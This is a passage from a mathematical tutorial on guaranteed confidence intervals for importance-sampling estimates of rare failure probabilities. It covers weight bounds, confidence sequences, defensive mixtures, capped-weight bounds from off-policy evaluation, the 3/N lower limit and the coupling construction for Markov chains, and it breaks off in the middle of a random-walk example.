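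Proving a weight bound of $2\times10^{-5}$ therefore also proves that $p$ is at most $2\times10^{-5}$, without any simulation. The simulation runs then tighten this bound. So proving a small $M$ is at least as hard as proving a small upper bound on the failure probability, and a clever proposal does not remove that difficulty.

The proof must also cover failing runs that were not sampled. In the two-region example, where the system also fails for $x<-3.2$, the largest weight among the roughly 5,000 failures in a typical batch is about 0.011. If the user sets $M$ to this value, all the importance-sampling intervals in the table are the same as before, and none of them contains the true $p$ of 0.00204.

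A correct bound can also be too large to be useful. Suppose the user of the two-region system can prove only that it never fails below $x=-5$. The weight bound is then $e^{19.5}$, about 290 million, and the resulting upper bound on $p$ is far above 1. Long paths cause a similar problem if the user can bound only the ratio at each step. In the coin example of the previous section, no toss multiplies the weight by more than 1.25, but over 100 tosses this allows a weight of nearly 5 billion. A useful $M$ has to come from an argument about whole failing paths, such as the one the coupling method provides.

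### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

All of these intervals are guaranteed only if the user fixes $N$ beforehand. Budde and colleagues showed that stopping once the interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show that for the standard fixed-$N$ intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson, there are confidence levels and values of $p$ at which an interval recomputed after every run is certain to exclude the true value at some point. A rule that stops at such a point always returns a wrong interval.

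A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one after each run, such that

$$\Pr\big(p\in C_N\ \text{for every } N\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The words "for every $N$" now stand inside the probability, so the user may stop at any time and for any reason.

One simple construction checks only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 runs and so on, and splits $\delta$ among the checks. Check number $i$ gets a fraction $6/(\pi^2i^2)$ of $\delta$, and these fractions add up to 1. The fifth check, after 16,000 runs, therefore gets 2.4% of $\delta$, and its interval is about 65% wider than one planned for 16,000 runs from the start.

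More efficient constructions use a betting argument. For each candidate value $q$ of the probability that a run fails and survives thinning, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if $q$ were correct. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a gambler who cannot go into debt ever reaches $1/\delta$ units in a fair game is at most $\delta$. The user discards every $q$ against which the gambler has reached $1/\delta$ units, and the remaining values form the interval. The intervals in this kind of sequence shrink nearly as fast as a fixed-$N$ interval. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier tools for Markov decision processes (Markov chains in which a controller chooses among actions) had reused all of $\delta$ at every check. Their own sound version still needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

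The betting argument works on thinned runs because they are yes-or-no outcomes. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) gives a construction for any independent values with known lower and upper limits, so a user can apply it directly to the weights.

### The defensive mixture

There is one way to get a weight bound for any system whatever. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing a fixed share of the runs from the original distribution. If $Q_0$ is the proposal that aims at failures and $\alpha$ is its share, then

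$$Q=\alpha Q_0+(1-\alpha)P,\qquad L=\frac{P}{\alpha Q_0+(1-\alpha)P}\ \le\ \frac1{1-\alpha}.$$

The bound holds no matter how badly $Q_0$ fits, and the user doesn't need to know where the failures are. For a Markov chain, the simulator has to choose between $Q_0$ and $P$ once, at the start of a run, and then compute the run's probability under both. If it chose again at every step, the bound would be $1/(1-\alpha)$ raised to the power of the number of steps.

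Hesterberg usually gives $P$ a share of 10% to 50%. One experiment used 40 draws at a time to estimate the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. The mean squared error (in squared percentage points) was 2.475 for crude Monte Carlo and 0.068 for a proposal centred at 2.326. Giving $P$ a 10% share raised the proposal's error only to 0.075. For the probability that the variable is below 2.326, a region the shifted proposal samples poorly, the same change cut the error from about 44,800 to 579.

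This protects the user from disaster, but the bound $1/(1-\alpha)$ is never below 1, so it is vacuous as an upper bound on $p$ and makes the additive term of the empirical Bernstein bound large. In the two-region example with a 10% share for $P$, $M$ is 10. In a batch of 10,000 runs, 1,000 come from $P$, and about half of all batches contain no left-hand failure. A batch without one gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 0.010, of which 0.0086 is the additive term. Unlike the normal interval, this bound lies above the true value of 0.00204, but 10,000 crude runs with 20 failures would have given a tighter one-sided bound of 0.0029.

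A defensive mixture can have a much smaller $M$ if the user knows more. Dividing through by $P$ gives

$$L=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,Q_0/P},$$

so if $Q_0$ makes every failing run at least $r$ times as likely as $P$ does, $M$ falls to $1/(1-\alpha+\alpha r)$. For the system that fails only above 3, $r$ is 90, and with $\alpha=0.9$ the bound falls from 10 to 0.012. The knowledge that does this is knowledge of the failure region. Without some such knowledge no proposal gets below the crude limit of roughly $3/N$, as the next section proves.

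### Certifying a set of starting states

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues build a certification method on the defensive mixture. The method takes a set of initial conditions from which a controller is supposed to meet its specification. This set comes from a simplified model, so the controller may still fail from some of these conditions in a more realistic simulator. The method estimates how often that happens when the initial condition follows a given distribution $P$.

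The randomness lies entirely in the initial condition. The weight is therefore a ratio of two densities that the user has written down, and the simulator can be a black box. To find a proposal, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction) learns from trial simulations where failures occur. The method encloses the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat faces, takes the uniform distribution on it as $Q_0$, and mixes this with $P$. Its upper bound on $p$ is the empirical Bernstein bound above with $M=1/(1-\alpha)$. (The theorem as printed has both error terms under the square root, but the proof gives the formula with the additive term outside.)

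One of the two systems the team tested was a cruise-control scenario in which a following car must brake in time to avoid the car in front. They computed the initial set for a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and then simulated one that brakes at only 3 m/s². From 100 million crude runs, they estimated the second car's failure probability at about 0.00845. The importance-sampling bound approached this value faster than the binomial bound from crude runs did.

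The other system, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, had to stay within a band of heights. With a million runs, $\delta$ of one in a million and $\alpha=0.15$, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the binomial bound. The true $p$ was about 0.0137.

These failures are not rare, and the method's advantage depends on that. With the quadrotor settings $M$ is 1.18, and the additive term is

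$$\frac{7\times1.18\times\ln(2{,}000{,}000)}{3\times999{,}999}\approx0.00004.$$

No outcome of the experiment can give a bound below 0.00004. A million crude Monte Carlo runs without a failure would give $1-\delta^{1/N}$, about 0.000014, at the same confidence. For a system that fails once in a million runs, crude Monte Carlo would usually give a bound about a third as large as importance sampling's. Importance sampling helps with the quadrotor because 0.00004 is small compared with its $p$ of 0.0137.

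Dietrich and colleagues also argue that when the proposal matches the failure region, the sample variance approaches zero and the bound converges at the rate $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. The variance cannot do that under a defensive mixture. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $p^2=(E_Q[Z\,\mathbf 1_F])^2\le E_Q[Z^2]\,Q(F)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}_Q(Z)\ \ge\ p^2\left(\frac1{Q(F)}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side is zero only if every run fails. A fixed share of the runs comes from $P$, and nearly all of those end safely, so $Q(F)$ is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)p$. For the quadrotor this bound is 0.16, so the variance is at best about 14 times smaller than that of crude Monte Carlo.

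The $1/\sqrt N$ term is then the larger of the two from about 56,000 runs onwards, even with a perfect $Q_0$. At a million runs the two terms total at least 0.0002, for a typical bound of 0.0139. Rounding and sampling noise could explain why the reported figure is slightly lower. In the cruise-control experiment, the team measured a rate close to $1/N$. The formula predicts that rate while the additive term dominates, but with more runs the rate must slow to $1/\sqrt N$.

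### Weight bounds that come from the model

In some applications the model itself supplies an $M$ well below 1. One is the simulation of bit errors in a communication link. The engineer specifies the distribution of the noise, so the likelihood ratio is an explicit formula. Suppose the noise is standard normal, an error occurs when it exceeds 5, and the engineer samples with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. The weight is

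$$L(x)=5\,e^{-0.48x^2}.$$

The likelihood ratio's maximum over all $x$ is 5, at $x=0$. Its maximum over the values that cause an error is $5e^{-12}$, or about 0.00003. The true error probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. With the smaller maximum as $M$ and 10,000 runs, thinning gives an interval of roughly $2.3\times10^{-7}$ to $3.5\times10^{-7}$. If the engineer uses 5 for $M$, the interval is worse than the one from crude Monte Carlo.

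In an early attempt at guaranteed intervals in this field, *Conservative Confidence Intervals of Importance Sampling Estimates*, Kosbar and Chang (1992) computed a deliberately wide interval for a simple biasing scheme. They concluded that the importance-sampling estimate might well be better than the crude one, but that the interval did not show it. They offered the work as a starting point and hoped that others would find tighter bounds. The empirical Bernstein inequality and the proof of Gaffke's conjecture came later, and either can tighten the interval when the weights vary much less than $M$ allows.

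Bounding the weights takes some ingenuity for graphical models. A graphical model describes many linked variables by a function $f(x)$ that is a product of simple factors. Dividing $f$ by its sum over all configurations, the partition function $\mathcal Z$, gives a probability distribution, but there are usually too many configurations to add up. Importance sampling can estimate $\mathcal Z$ as the average of $w(x)=f(x)/q(x)$ over draws from a proposal $q$. For an arbitrary proposal, finding the largest possible $w$ may be a hard optimisation problem over all configurations.

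Liu, Fisher and Ihler (2015), in *Probabilistic Variational Bounds for Graphical Models*, choose the proposal so that the bound comes with it. They begin with an existing method that breaks the model into tree-shaped models $p_T$ with shares $\rho_T$ that add up to 1. Trees are easy to sample and to solve exactly. The method yields a number $U$, known to be at least $\mathcal Z$, and the identity

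$$f(x)=U\prod_T p_T(x)^{\rho_T}.$$

The product is a weighted geometric mean of the tree probabilities. The proposal is the arithmetic mean with the same shares, $q(x)=\sum_T\rho_T\,p_T(x)$, which is sampled by picking a tree $T$ with probability $\rho_T$ and drawing $x$ from $p_T$. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so the upper bound $U$ on the answer also bounds the weights, with $w(x)\le U$ for every configuration. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives an interval with $M=U$.

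Liu and colleagues calculate how many draws the interval needs to be useful. If $U$ is a loose bound, the sampled upper bound improves on it after 12 draws at $\delta=0.025$. The lower bound needs more draws to rise above zero, roughly $6\,(U/\mathcal Z)\ln(2/\delta)$, which is about 26,000 when $U$ is 1,000 times too large. In tests on a grid of 100 two-valued variables with strong interactions, proposals from two other standard approximations gave estimates that were still too low after 10,000 draws, because the proposals missed much of the probability. Estimates from the mixture of trees converged to the correct value.

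## What can be guaranteed without a known bound

Every interval in the previous section requires a proven weight bound $M$, and often no such bound exists, as in the two-region example. Without $M$, a user can still get a guaranteed lower bound on $p$, and it is sometimes tight. Guaranteed upper bounds also exist, but if the failures could be anywhere, no proposal reliably gives a smaller upper bound than crude Monte Carlo.

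### Why an unbounded mean has no useful interval

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, studied classes of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a confidence set contains the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every distribution in such a class, then under each of these distributions it also contains any given real number with probability at least $1-\delta$. An interval with this guarantee therefore has infinite expected length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) states the theorem in this form.

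Conversely, a rule that always returns a finite interval has no guaranteed coverage. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) puts its worst-case error probability at one, meaning that for some distributions in the class the interval almost always misses the mean. Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, because the class of distributions with finite variance also satisfies the theorem's conditions. Deciding after each observation whether to continue sampling doesn't help either. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the theorem for such procedures.

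Importance-sampling weights are never negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but the idea behind it still rules out a useful upper bound. Suppose a rule gives an upper bound $u$ that is valid for every non-negative random variable with mean at most 1. Let $Z$ be one such variable, with mean $p$, and pick any number $m$ between $p$ and 1. Now build a second variable that behaves like $Z$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes a single large value, chosen so that the overall mean is $m$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a batch of $N$ draws from the second variable doesn't contain the large value and looks just like a batch from the first. The rule must report at least $m$ for the second variable with probability $1-\delta$, so for the first variable

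$$\Pr(u\ge m)\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big).$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the last term disappears. The argument holds for every $m$ below 1, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule gives an upper bound of at least 1. A failure probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound is uninformative.

Anything better requires a further assumption. *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the moments of the distribution, which allows valid intervals even for variables with no upper limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that the values are non-negative, and obtains valid tests of the mean even when the variance is infinite. Non-negativity helps only with lower bounds, because a rare value that the sample missed can make the true mean higher than it looks but not lower.

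### A guaranteed lower bound from capped weights

Much of the work on such lower bounds comes from off-policy evaluation, a problem in reinforcement learning. A company has records of decisions made under its current policy, for example about which advertisement to show, and wants to know how well a new policy would do before using it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the records come from an old policy $\beta$, the weight of a run with $T$ decisions is

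$$L=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Customers respond to a given action with the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio. The company therefore needs to know its two policies but not how customers behave.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, fix a cap $c$ and replace each weighted outcome $Z_j$ by $Y_j=\min(Z_j,c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so any valid lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is also a valid lower bound on the mean of $Z$. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality gives such a bound with $c$ in place of $M$. (Their theorem also allows a different cap for each run, which is useful when the records come from several old policies.)

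The bound was tested on a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Outcomes were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each run had 20 steps. The largest possible weighted outcome was over a billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The table gives the 95% lower bounds.

| Method | Lower bound on the mean |
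|---|---|
| Hoeffding, with the largest possible value as $M$ | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, with the same $M$ | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped weights | 0.154 |

Anderson's 1969 method doesn't need $M$ either. It puts a confidence band around the whole distribution function of the data and uses the lowest mean of any distribution that fits inside the band as the lower bound.

A low cap discards part of the mean, while a high cap makes the additive term of the empirical Bernstein bound large. The best cap in this experiment was about 100. The guarantee holds only if the user chooses the cap $c$ without looking at the runs used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with 5% of the runs and compute the bound from the other 95%.

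In the two-region example, suppose the engineer sets the cap at 0.0111, the weight at $x=3$. A typical batch of 10,000 runs then gives a 95% lower bound of 0.00127. The bound is correct, since the true $p$ is 0.00204, even though the batch missed the left-hand region. A lower bound is the right kind of guarantee for a company that wants to know whether a new policy earns enough, but for someone certifying a system, it shows only that the system fails at least that often.

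### Turning the lower bound into an upper bound

Capping doesn't give an upper bound directly, because the capped mean may lie far below the true one. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, get around this by subtracting the largest possible outcome before weighting. If the outcome $X$ is at most 1, then $L(X-1)$ is never positive, and its long tail points downwards. Since the weights average to 1 under $Q$,

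$$E_Q[LX]=1-E_Q[L(1-X)].$$

A lower bound on the expectation on the right therefore gives an upper bound on the expectation on the left. When $X$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, we find a lower bound on the probability of ending safely and subtract it from 1.

The user now has to weight the safe runs too, and a proposal that is good at producing failures may be bad at sampling safe runs. If $Q$ omits some safe paths, the upper bound is still valid, but it is too high by at least the probability of those paths. The zero-variance proposal produces no safe runs, so its upper bound is 1.

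In the two-region example, the proposal is centred at 3, while most safe inputs under $P$ are near 0, where the weight is around 90. With 10,000 runs and the best choice of cap, the upper bound on $p$ is typically about 0.58. A proposal closer to $P$ gives a tighter upper bound, but the improvement is limited. When $Q$ equals $P$, every weight is 1, and if no run fails, the bound is about $8.6/N$, compared with $3/N$ for the Clopper–Pearson method on the same runs.

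Chandak and colleagues developed the trick for a different purpose, to bound how much the outcomes of a new policy vary, which requires upper and lower bounds on two expectations. They tested it on a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients, a recommender system and a small grid world. The guaranteed intervals were wide. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed runs, were narrower, but they are only approximate and can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows.

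### Intervals from a known second moment

Even when the weights have no maximum, the user may be able to calculate their mean square, $E_Q[L^2]$, which depends only on $P$ and $Q$, not on where the system fails. For two normal distributions, the mean square is finite if the variance of $P$ is less than twice the variance of $Q$, whereas the weights have a maximum only if $Q$ has the larger variance or is identical to $P$.

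Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use this mean square in Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For a yes-or-no outcome, their bound is

$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,E_Q[L^2]}{\delta N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the same margin works for an upper bound. Their purpose is to train policies on old data. An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is badly wrong, so they pick the one with the highest lower bound instead. The bound falls as the new policy moves away from the old one.

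The margin is too wide for rare failures. In the two-region example, $E_Q[L^2]$ is $e^9$, or about 8,100, so the margin is 3.9 with 10,000 runs at 95% confidence. A better proposal can't help much, because the weights average 1 and so their mean square is at least 1. Getting an upper bound of 0.001 would therefore take at least 19 million runs, whereas 3,000 crude runs are enough if none of them fails.

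The user would do better with a limit $V$ on $E_Q[Z^2]$, the mean square over failing runs only, but it has the same drawback as a small $M$. Since $p^2\le E_Q[Z^2]\le V$, proving the limit $V$ also proves that $p$ is at most $\sqrt V$, before any simulation.

These margins also grow quickly as $\delta$ shrinks. Going from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.00005$ takes about 1,000 times as many runs for the same width. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, prove that this is unavoidable for the ordinary estimate if the user knows only the mean square. For given $N$ and $\delta$, there are cases in which the error is about as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows with probability at least $\delta$. (The printed statement has $1-\delta$ here, which Chebyshev's inequality rules out.)

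Such a case arises when one outcome has probability $\delta/N$ under $Q$ and weight $\sqrt{IN/\delta}$, so that it contributes $I$ to the mean square. A batch contains this outcome with probability about $\delta$, and when it does, the outcome alone adds $\sqrt{I/(\delta N)}$ to the estimate.

Capping the weights removes these large errors. It also lowers the expected estimate, but the mean square limits the loss: with a cap of $\tau$, the loss is at most $E_Q[L^2]/\tau$. Liang and colleagues choose the cap that minimises the total error bound, which for a finite mean square is $\tau=\sqrt{3N\,E_Q[L^2]/\ln(2/\delta)}$. With $\hat p_\tau$ for the estimate from capped weights, the result is

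$$|\hat p_\tau-p|\ \le\ 2.57\sqrt{\frac{E_Q[L^2]\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is a two-sided interval, which capping alone could not provide. At 95% confidence it's slightly wider than Chebyshev's, with a margin of $4.9\sqrt{E_Q[L^2]/N}$ instead of 4.5 times the same square root. At $\delta$ of one in a million, the multiplier is 9.8 instead of 1,000. If the mean square is infinite but some lower power of the weights has a finite mean, the method still works, but the interval shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

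### Self-normalised weights

Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\tilde p=\frac{\sum_j L(\omega_j)\,\mathbf 1[\omega_j\in F]}{\sum_j L(\omega_j)}.$$

This self-normalised estimate has some bias, but it always lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights are. Its variance is therefore finite even without capping the weights.

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, derive a guaranteed lower bound of this kind. With high probability the sum of the weights is at least

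$$N_x=N-\sqrt{2xN\,E_Q[L^2]},$$

where $x$ sets the confidence level. The lower bound is the self-normalised estimate minus an error margin, multiplied by $N_x/N$ to allow for the bias. The margin depends on how much the estimate would change if the user redrew a single run. In place of $M$, the user needs to know the distribution of the weights, which follows from the two policies.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) tightens the bound for problems with a single decision per run, such as choosing a label for an image. The method keeps the observed situations fixed and simulates new actions from the old policy to work out how much the estimate varies. The proof requires that exactly one action in each situation earns the reward, as when each image has one correct label. In the paper's tests,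 selecting policies by this lower bound worked better than the main alternatives.

The 2019 bound also applies to the probability of ending safely, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on $p$. The factor $N_x/N$ keeps that upper bound from being small. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the upper bound is at least 0.049 for any proposal, even when $Q = P$. For the proposal in the two-region example, $N_x$ is negative, so the method gives no information.

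### Why no proposal beats 3/N

None of these upper bounds improves on crude Monte Carlo for a rare failure. Better inequalities would not help, because the methods use only what the user knows about $P$ and $Q$ and place no restriction on which runs fail. Under those conditions, no method can guarantee an upper bound below $3/N$.

Suppose the failure set $F$ could be any set of runs, the user draws $N$ independent runs from a fixed proposal $Q$, and none of them fails. The user then reports an upper bound $u_0$. If $F$ has probability $Q(F)$ under the proposal, a batch contains no failures with probability $(1-Q(F))^N$. This is more than $\delta$ whenever $Q(F)$ is less than $1-\delta^{1/N}$. If $u_0$ were smaller than $P(F)$ for such a set, the user would report a wrong bound with probability greater than $\delta$. A valid rule must therefore satisfy

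$$u_0\ \ge\ P(F)\qquad\text{for every } F \text{ with } Q(F)<1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

We still have to show that at least one of these sets is as probable under $P$ as it is under $Q$. Pick any $q$ below $1-\delta^{1/N}$. Sort all possible runs from heaviest to lightest, placing any that $Q$ can't produce first, and add them to $F$ in that order until $Q(F)=q$. Let $t$ be the weight at the cut-off. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other set with probability $q$ under $Q$ is more probable under $P$ than $F$ is.

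If $t$ is at least 1, every run in $F$ has a weight of at least 1, so $P(F)\ge q$. If $t$ is below 1, every run outside $F$ has a weight below 1, so the runs outside $F$ have a total probability under $P$ of less than $1-q$, and again $P(F)\ge q$. Since $q$ can be as close to $1-\delta^{1/N}$ as we like,

$$u_0\ \ge\ 1-\delta^{1/N}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

which is about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Crude Monte Carlo achieves exactly this with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

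For a proposal that differs a lot from $P$, the true limit is much higher. For example, suppose 10,000 runs from the proposal centred at 3 produce no failures. The heaviest runs are those with the lowest $x$. The set $x<-0.43$ has probability 0.33 under $P$ but only 0.0003 under $Q$, so the runs could all miss it. A user who has no idea where the system fails must therefore report an upper bound of at least 0.33. Seeing failures above 3 wouldn't help, because even a user who knew everything about that region couldn't rule out failures below $-0.43$. With a defensive mixture that draws 10% of its runs from $P$, the upper bound after a batch with no failures is between $3/N$ and $30/N$.

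A closely related result comes from the testing of nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The software of the system at the Sizewell B power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand. The usual calculation assumes that each type of emergency is as common in the tests as in real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, drop that assumption. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of real emergencies and a share $\hat p_i$ of the tests, and no test fails, their upper bound is

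$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right)\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the largest ratio can't be below 1, and the bound can't be below $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. Bishop and Povyakalo find the worst case by assigning failures to types in decreasing order of ratio, which is the Neyman–Pearson ordering again.

Their numerical example has 3,000 tests, of which only six concern one rare type of emergency. If the tests match real operation, the 95% bound is about 0.001. If that type actually makes up 10.2% of emergencies instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.051 using the formula, or 0.040 using an exact numerical solution. Adding 300 tests of that type brings the bound back to about 0.001. With those extra tests, the bound is still little more than 0.002 if a different type is ten percentage points more common instead.

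### Adaptive sampling and small sets of inputs

The argument above assumed that the user fixes $Q$ in advance and reports the same bound after every clean batch. Choosing each run based on earlier ones, or reporting a smaller bound when the runs happen to cover the space well, does not help much. We can show this by choosing the failure set at random.

Divide the space of possible runs into a huge number of cells, each equally probable under $P$, and mark each cell as failing with probability $q$, independently of the others. The failing cells then have a total probability very close to $q$. However the user chooses the $N$ runs, they fall into at most $N$ cells, so the chance that none of them fails is at least $(1-q)^N$. Until a run fails, the user sees only safe outcomes, so an adaptive search proceeds exactly as it would on a system that never fails. Write $\Pr_0(u<q)$ for the probability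 that the user reports a bound below $q$ on such a system. A valid rule can report a bound that is too low with probability at most $\delta$, so

$$(1-q)^N\,\Pr\nolimits_0(u<q)\ \le\ \delta.$$

At 95% confidence, this means at most 14% of batches on a perfectly safe system can give a bound below $1/N$, and at least half must give a bound of $2.3/N$ or more. Some batches can give a bound below $3/N$, but the user can't rely on this. An adaptive search may find failures much faster than crude Monte Carlo, but if it finds none, it guarantees hardly more than crude Monte Carlo would.

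Both versions of the argument also assumed that the space is continuous, or at least that no single run has much probability. If there are only a few possible inputs, the limit can disappear. Suppose a system has 100 possible inputs, each of which either always fails or never does, and the user tests 1,000 inputs chosen uniformly at random. The tests would all miss a given failing input with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If no test fails, the user can therefore report an upper bound of zero. Long runs of a Markov chain, by contrast, have so many possible paths that each one has negligible probability. The limit applies to them almost unchanged, provided that any set of paths could be the failing one.

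### What knowledge of the failing runs is worth

That last condition is where a user can gain something. If the user can prove that every possible failing run has a weight of at most $M$, the heavy sets used in the argument can't be failure sets. Then $P(F)\le M\,Q(F)$, and after $N$ clean runs the upper bound is

$$u=M\big(1-\delta^{1/N}\big).$$

To show at 95% confidence that the failure probability $p$ is at most one in a billion, a user who knows nothing about the failure set needs about three billion runs without a failure, whatever the proposal distribution. With a proven weight bound of $M = 10^{-8}$, 29 such runs are enough, because the bound alone puts $p$ at no more than $10^{-8}$ and the runs only have to lower that limit by a factor of ten.

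This knowledge can take several forms. Arief and colleagues assume that raising an input never turns a failure into a success. For some controllers, a mathematical certificate limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For a Markov chain with a known transition table, the user already knows which paths fail, but still needs a bound on those paths' weights that doesn't require solving the whole chain.

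## The coupling construction for Markov chains

Barbot and colleagues bound the weights of failing paths without solving the whole chain. They replace the original chain with a simpler one in which failure is more likely, solve the simpler chain numerically, and build the proposal from its failure probabilities. Every failing run then has the same weight, known before simulation, so a count of failures and a Clopper–Pearson interval are enough. The difficult step is proving that the simpler chain overestimates failure probabilities in the way the bound requires, which they do using coupling.

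### The reduced chain and the one-step condition

A function $f$ maps each state $s$ of the original chain to a state $f(s)$ of a simpler chain, called the reduced chain. Many original states may map to the same reduced state. The reduced chain has its own failure state and safe end state, and it reaches one of them with probability 1. Only the original failure state maps to the reduced failure state, and likewise for the safe end states.

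Write $\nu(x)$ for the probability that the reduced chain fails when it starts from $x$. The user finds these numbers by solving one linear equation per reduced state, and then defines

$$h(s)=\nu(f(s))$$

for every original state. The user can look up $h(s)$ for any state the simulation visits, even if the original chain has too many states to list.

The function $h$ stands in for the true failure probability $\mu$, which nobody knows. The expected value of $\mu$ after one step equals its present value. For $h$, Barbot and colleagues require an inequality:

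$$\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,h(s')\ \le\ h(s)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ with } h(s)>0.$$

On average, then, $h$ never rises from one step to the next. Such a function is called superharmonic, and its values along a run form a supermartingale. If $h(s)$ is zero, failure must also be impossible from $s$ in the original chain. Barbot and colleagues call a reduced chain that meets these conditions a reduction with guaranteed variance.

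### Why every failing run has the same weight

The proposal is the zero-variance formula with $h$ in place of $\mu$. For every next state $s'$ other than the safe one,

$$Q(s,s')=P(s,s')\,\frac{h(s')}{h(s)}.$$

With $\mu$ these probabilities would add up to 1. With $h$ they add up to at most 1, by the one-step condition, and the proposal sends the missing probability to the safe end state:

$$Q(s,\text{safe})=1-\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,\frac{h(s')}{h(s)}.$$

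The original chain may have no such transition from $s$. This causes no bias, because a run that ends safely counts as zero anyway.

A failing run never uses the added transitions, so each of its steps contributes the ratio $h(\omega_{i-1})/h(\omega_i)$ to the weight. The product telescopes:

$$L(\omega)=\frac{h(\omega_0)}{h(\omega_1)}\cdot\frac{h(\omega_1)}{h(\omega_2)}\cdots\frac{h(\omega_{n-1})}{h(\omega_n)}=\frac{h(s_0)}{h(\text{failed})}=h(s_0).$$

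The length of the run doesn't matter, and neither does the route. A run contributes either 0 or $h(s_0)$ to the estimate. Since the estimate is unbiased,

$$p=h(s_0)\,Q(F).$$

The results for a known weight bound apply with $M=h(s_0)$. The failure probability $p$ is at most $h(s_0)$. Each run contributes either 0 or $h(s_0)$, so the variance of its contribution is exactly $p\,h(s_0)-p^2$. Multiplying the Clopper–Pearson interval for $Q(F)$ by $h(s_0)$ gives a guaranteed confidence interval for $p$.

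The simulation under $Q$ also stops with probability 1. The probability under $Q$ that a run is still going after $n$ steps is the sum of $P(\omega)\,h(\omega_n)/h(s_0)$ over all unfinished paths. Since $h$ is at most 1, this is at most $1/h(s_0)$ times the same probability under $P$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

The moves to the safe state gradually reduce the number of runs that can still fail. A variant in Barbot (2014), *Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique*, makes this easier to see. Let $c(s)$ be the sum of the proposed probabilities out of $s$, which is at most 1 by the condition. The variant divides each probability by $c(s)$ instead of sending the remainder to the safe state, so every run fails if failure is reachable from every state on the way. The weight of a run is then $h(s_0)$ multiplied by the value of $c$ at each state it left, so it is at most $h(s_0)$.

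Thinning would keep such a run with probability $L/h(s_0)$, the product of those factors. The 2012 proposal applies the factors one at a time, since a run avoids the extra move out of $s$ with probability $c(s)$. Barbot pairs this variant with Hoeffding's inequality, but Gaffke's interval would now be the better choice.

As with any weight bound, the number of runs needed depends on how far $h(s_0)$ lies above $p$. Barbot advises keeping $h(s_0)$ within about three orders of magnitude of $p$. At that limit, achieving a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs.

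### An invented random walk

In an invented example, a walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 starts at 1. Reaching 10 is a failure, and reaching 0 is a safe end. At each step the walk goes up by one with probability 0.3 at odd positions and 0.25 at even positions, and otherwise goes down by one. The probability of going up therefore never exceeds 0.3.

The reduced chain is the walk that goes up with probability 0.3 everywhere, and $f$ leaves the position unchanged. The standard formula for such a walk gives

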